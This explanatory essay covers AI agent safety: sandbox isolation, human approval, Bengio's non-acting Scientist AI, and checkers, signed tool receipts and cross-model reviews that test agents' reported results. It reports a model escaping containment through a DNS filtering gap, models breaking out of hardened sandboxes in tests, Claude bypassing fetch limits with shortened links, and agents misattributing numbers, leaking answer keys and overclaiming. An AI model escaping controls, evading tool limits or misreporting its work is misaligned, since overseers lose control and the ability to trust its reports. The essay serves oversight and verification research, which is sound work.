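Laboratory tests can also cause harm that no backup can undo. An agent that doesn't know whether two chemicals react violently can't safely find out by mixing them. It has to rely on records, calculations, or a person who knows, even though a direct test would be most informative in these cases.

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that could search the web and plan experiments for laboratory equipment. Asked to make 11 dangerous substances, including illegal drugs and chemical weapons, the agent offered a way to make four. It refused the other seven, five of them only after a web search had shown what the substance was. Searching helped the agent recognise those dangers, but an agent can also use a search to find out how to make something. GPT-4 is several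 generations old, so these proportions are weak evidence about current systems.

The knowledge gained from a test can be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which drug-design software looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. The researchers synthesized none of them. Cutting the software off from the internet would not have removed the danger, because the list itself was harmful and people could read it.

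Laboratories can build limits on temperatures, quantities and materials into their equipment, so that an agent cannot override them. Anthropic has begun trials of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Such a standard could make each action safer, but deciding whether to run an experiment at all requires someone to consider what its result could be used for.

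### Isolation, approval and reversible actions

The incidents of 2026 led developers to restrict live internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

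OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate rules for models in research, in use by its staff and in public use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

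A sandbox only helps if it is closed, and that needs testing. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between supposedly separate tasks.

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It had already asked outside testers of its models' hacking abilities to keep the internet off by default, check the sandbox before each evaluation and make sure the task has a permitted solution. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, and an agent that believes it may mistake a real website for a fake one.

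Other safeguards leave some access in place. An agent can make its changes on a copy of a database, keep a backup, or show a person what a command would do before running it. These measures protect against many of the coding accidents, but nobody can take back a sent email or a published secret.

For actions that can't be undone, a developer can require human approval. Suppose an action has a probability q of causing a loss H, and a reviewer catches a share c of the harmful actions at a cost of k per review. Review is then worthwhile if

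cqH > k

If a harmful action would lose $10,000 and a reviewer catches 80% of such actions, reviewing an action with a one-in-a-thousand risk prevents $8 in losses on average. At a risk of one in a hundred thousand, it prevents eight cents. If each review costs $2, it makes sense to review payments, deletions and messages to strangers, but not every file an agent opens. Reviewers who see too many harmless requests may also stop looking closely, which lowers the catch rate, c. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

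### What an isolated agent cannot find out

Isolation limits what an agent can learn. An agent in a closed sandbox can run a test suite, but it can't check today's price, read a paper published last week or find out whether a service accepts its requests. The plugin that started with a mock client and hung with the real services would have passed any test in such a sandbox. An agent there can still be truthful if it claims only what it tested, in this case that the plugin starts with a mock client, and says that nobody has tried it with the real services.

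Developers can restore some of the access to information that isolation removes. A stored copy of the web lets an agent look things up without contacting anyone, though the copy will be out of date and may include planted pages. A list of permitted sites gives fresher information. Even with read-only access, a request to a website can carry data out or trigger an action, and Claude got around the limits on its fetching tool by using shortened links. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding controls on which parts of the network an agent can reach.

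A sandbox can also provide evidence. SINGED identified the counterfeits by watching what each program did when it ran. An agent could likewise run an unfamiliar package without a network connection and watch whether it tries to send anything. This shows only what the program does under those conditions, and malicious software may do nothing harmful until it detects a real connection.

### A scientist that does not act

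Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposes going further and building systems that do not act at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set this out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. In the ideal case, the probability it gives to an answer y to a question x is

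P(y | x, D) = Σ P(t | D) P(y | x, t)

where D is the data, t is a theory and the sum runs over all the theories. The system would not commit itself to one favoured explanation, so its answers would reflect its uncertainty.

Scientist AI would have no goals in the world, and so no reason to deceive a software maintainer or make its own predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help human scientists and to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. The system judging whether Mythos 5's targets were real would then have no stake in the answer.

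The obvious objection is that some questions can be answered only by intervening. In the earlier example of a disease and its symptom, a Scientist AI that initially gave the two causal models equal probability would still give each 50% after seeing all the passive data. Those probabilities are correct given the evidence, but a doctor couldn't use them to determine whether treating the symptom would help. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience relies on a similar point.

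A system that doesn't act can still learn from other people's actions, because the records it studies include clinical trials and other experiments. It can also calculate that a drug acting on the symptom would distinguish the two models, and recommend that test to a doctor. The proposal therefore separates choosing an experiment from the power to carry it out, and the disagreement is largely about how much this would slow things down.

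The delay would matter little for a clinical trial, which takes years and needs human approval anyway, but much more for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon. There will be strong pressure to remove the person and send the system's recommendations directly to a robot or a command line. The combined system would again be an agent, able to test its claims and to cause side effects while doing so.

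## Checks that tie claims to recorded results

Isolating an agent protects other people from its experiments, but it doesn't show whether the agent described those experiments correctly. Checking that requires comparing its claims with its records. The quickest method is to search the agent's files for each number in its paper, but this misses most false numbers because they also appear in the files.

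Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown*. Of these, 211 were reported results. The labellers traced 158 of the results to the right source and found no proper support for the other 53. Of those 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the agent's files. After weighting for how the researchers sampled the numbers, about four in five unsupported results were misattributed.

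One paper gave a model's error as 0.045, which was the standard deviation from another run. Another credited the new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. In a third case, the only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A simple search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. It also accepted 88% of the false values the researchers made by slightly changing reported ones. Agents save so many numbers that almost any value will match something.

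### Matching a number to the right result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at what each number describes. It is an ordinary program with no language model. It searches the agent's result files but ignores its notes and code, since a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. For each number in the paper, the checker does the following:

1. It finds saved values that round to the reported number. If the paper gives v to d decimal places, a saved value u matches if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages it also tries 100u, so 0.0804 in a file matches 8.04% in the paper.
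2. It scores how well the context of each match fits. C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the saved value's label and file name. The score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), which rises with the number of shared words and penalises long, general descriptions. If C has eight words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or about 0.35.
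3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false numbers close to the reported one.
4. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every decoy.

For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. The paper that reported a configuration setting of 0.1000 as a result narrowly failed the check, with a score of 0.11.

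Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, human labellers judged 78 (92%) traceable. On papers not used to develop the checker, they judged 27 of 29 traceable. Most of this precision comes from the context score. Without it, about 77% of the accepted numbers were traceable. Adding the decoy test didn't improve precision on the labelled numbers, but it cut the pass rate for deliberately false values from 18.9% to 1.3%, so it would matter most with an agent that made numbers up.

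The checker certified only 23% of the reported results, but 57% of the uncertified numbers in the held-out papers were traceable. These figures imply that about 66% of all the results in those papers were traceable, so a reader who learns that a number was not certified should lower their confidence that it is traceable only from 66% to 57%. The checker often missed a correct source because the sentence contained several numbers or because another entry had a more similar label.

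Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the labellers had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. When the model and the checker both accepted a number that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, they were right 51 times out of 52. This suggests certifying the numbers that both accept and sending the rest to a person.

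### Differences between agents

The researchers ran the checker on 99 of the papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three questions about the source of numbers to each paper, so it may have checked little beyond the headline results.

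Some of the gap may come from the way agents label their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because the checker certified about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. But they chose the sample so that about 40% of the numbers in each paper were certified, which would make those figures more similar. To certify 63% of all Sol's numbers at its usual precision, the checker must have found the source of well over half of the traceable ones, compared with about a third in the weighted sample. Sol's files were probably easier to match, which is useful in itself because clear labels would also help a person checking them.

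An agent could avoid many misattributions by having a program copy each number from its result file into the paper, instead of retyping it. The program could still copy from the wrong file, but anyone could see which file it used.

### Tool receipts

Numbers are only some of an agent's claims. It may also say that it searched a mailbox or found nothing there. Basu proposes that the scaffold write a receipt each time it runs a tool. The receipt records:

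- the name of the tool
- a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the input and another of the output
- the number of results and selected facts, such as the sender of an email
- the time and duration of the call
- a signature made with a secret key that the model never sees

The scaffold can reject the agent's claim that it searched the mailbox if the agent can't cite a valid receipt, and it can flag the difference if the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three. The agent can't forge a receipt without the key. But in Basu's published layout, the signature covers the fingerprint of the output and not the count or the selected facts, so a careful verifier would have to work those out again from the stored output.

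Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented responses, 1,200 of which contained inserted errors. It detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. It detected fewer of the inferences presented as facts (82%), because it relies partly on the model to label its own inferences. If one response in twenty contained an error like those inserted, just over half of the system's warnings would be correct at these rates. Real errors may also be subtler than inserted ones.

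A receipt proves that the scaffold ran a tool and received a certain output. The output may still be wrong, or the agent may draw a bad conclusion from it. For example, an agent might search the wrong mailbox, find nothing, and conclude that an email doesn't exist, and the receipt for that search would still be valid.

A receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that guards against this by fingerprinting the claim, the passage it cites, the source version and the action log together. Changing any of them breaks the match. The system caught 1,275 of 1,280 test substitutions, such as moving a citation to a different claim. When the citation and the log were separate, a check caught only 18% of swapped claims. A shared run number raised this to 23%, and binding the records together raised it to 99%.

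Even a correctly bound passage may not support the claim. In one test with intact records, 16 claims were written to share words with a passage that didn't support them, and a simple word-matching rule accepted them all. The system also relies on the software that recorded the run, so it can't detect false entries made at that stage.

### What each check catches and costs

Other checks require more work but can catch errors that receipts miss:

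| Check | Errors it is best at catching | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run log | Invented actions and false reports of success | Searching a long record |
| Hidden tests | Work that passes only the agent's own tests | Writing the tests and keeping them from the agent |
| Plan fixed before the run | Dropped comparisons and results chosen afterwards | Writing the plan and explaining any changes |
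| Independent rerun | Results that the saved code and data don't produce | Computing time |
| Reviewer from another model family | Mistakes that the first model tends to overlook | A second model and some false alarms |

A complete log is the most widely useful of these checks because most of the others need one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a spending report and replies only that the job is done. The saved report puts spending at Amazon at $1,147, but the account data in the log show $1,832.48. A reader with only the reply or the report would not see the error.

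Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, a system that searches both the agent's log and its finished work, then checks each piece of evidence before using it. They tested it on 2,586 human-labelled requirements from 100 tasks. Its F1 for finding unmet requirements was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's response. Sauron cost about $3 per task and the simpler judge about 76 cents. The two systems differ in more than what they read, but in a separate comparison, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the log.

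On tasks with a planted failure, Sauron caught 97% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the matching clean versions. The simpler judge, even with the whole log, caught 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. It did especially badly when the log showed an action that had not changed anything, because detecting that error requires comparing the log with the result. FaithDetector, which compares a coding agent's report with its trace, could miss such a case if nobody had checked the result before the report.

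Hidden tests don't rely on the agent's account of its work, but they take a lot of work to write and cover only what their author thought of. The 222 tests of the data table, for example, missed the unused library.

### Plans and reruns

When an agent decides what to measure after seeing the results, it can leave out whatever went badly. A dated plan makes the omission visible. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent saved its plans before each experiment, in records that it could add to but was not supposed to rewrite. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each draft paper with the plans, reran the analysis and wrote a review.

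One paper asked whether data derived from satellite images help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. The agent had planned to repeat the analysis with the satellite data shuffled, because if shuffled data helped as much as the real data, the improvement would not be evidence that the images contained anything useful. The shuffled data did help as much, but the draft's abstract still presented the improvement and did not apply a rule the agent had written before seeing the results. After the review, the agent changed its conclusion to say that it had not established any gain from the satellite data.

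The plan helped because a reviewer read it and could point to a rule the agent had set for itself, though it didn't prevent the misleading abstract. People need the same discipline. Ko Fujimura, who ran the study, had registered a plan for five runs after a pilot. When he already knew three of the results, he decided to count the pilot and cancel the last run. He disclosed the change, and the registered plan lets readers see exactly what he altered.

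The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts. The reviews took between 20 and 73 minutes, and the analyses were small enough to run on a laptop. For an experiment that needs weeks of computing, an independent rerun could take as much computing as the original. Checking saved records takes much less. Hu and colleagues needed 1.3 milliseconds to recheck a stored run and 16.9 seconds, almost 13,000 times as long, to execute it again. However, only rerunning it would show whether the result comes out the same.

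All five reruns succeeded, yet the reviewer asked for major revisions to four of the papers. The main faults were in how the agents had interpreted or presented their results. One abstract, for instance, led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned comparisons that had produced different results.

### Reviewers from another model family

A second review is less useful if it comes from the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports on reviews of 30 documents with 150 known errors. The reviewer scored an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session, where it couldn't see the conversation behind a document, and 27.1% in the original session. That difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62%.

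A reviewer from another model family may not share the first model's mistakes, but its ability also matters, and it may apply a different standard. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers that GPT-6 Astra had judged, using the same questions. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while Astra passed 6. Opus was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's own models, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

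Models from different families can still share assumptions, since they learn from much of the same text. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team gave one agent the separate job of reviewing the others' protein designs. The reviews helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared some assumptions.

### Referees that read text and referees that run code

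*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall and published in November 2026, reports the largest trial of agents checking one another. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), over twelve weeks 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

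One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. In one test, its referees read only the text of 16 flawed drafts and 16 corrected versions. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions because those described the limitation. An objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which made it almost no evidence of an uncorrected flaw.

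Reading the code was far more informative. When the account ran out of credit and the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor inspected the code of three submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious mismatch in each between what the code did and what the paper claimed. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the tested model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the study.

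A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had some sense of which criticisms mattered, but about half of the major ones did not change the conclusion. A written criticism therefore seems most useful as a proposal for a test that someone still has to run.

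About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same models had the same blind spots. The study also compared work from many laboratories with different budgets and topics, so its figures describe this community more than agents in general.

### Traceable claims from poor experiments

These agents were good at keeping numbers consistent with their files. Audits that recomputed headline findings from the saved output reproduced every claim tested. The agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

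Suppose a study finds that a training method improves accuracy by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 7. The result isn't significant, but the method could still improve accuracy by as much as 7 points. An agent can fairly write "we found no significant improvement", but it would be overclaiming if it wrote "the method doesn't work". A number checker would confirm the 2-point figure and a rerun would reproduce it in either case, so neither check would catch the overclaim.

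The records can also be accurate when the experiment is faulty. Some agents in the same community plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could query a model, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Even if each point on such a plot could be traced to a log entry, someone would still have to notice that the entries recorded failed requests, not bad answers from the model.

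Another paper in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* estimated changes in the variety of crops grown in Switzerland. It used farmers' declarations both as the true answer and as the source of the labels its method used. Any mistake in the declarations would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. An inspector who visited the fields could find such mistakes, but rerunning the analysis would give the same answer every time.
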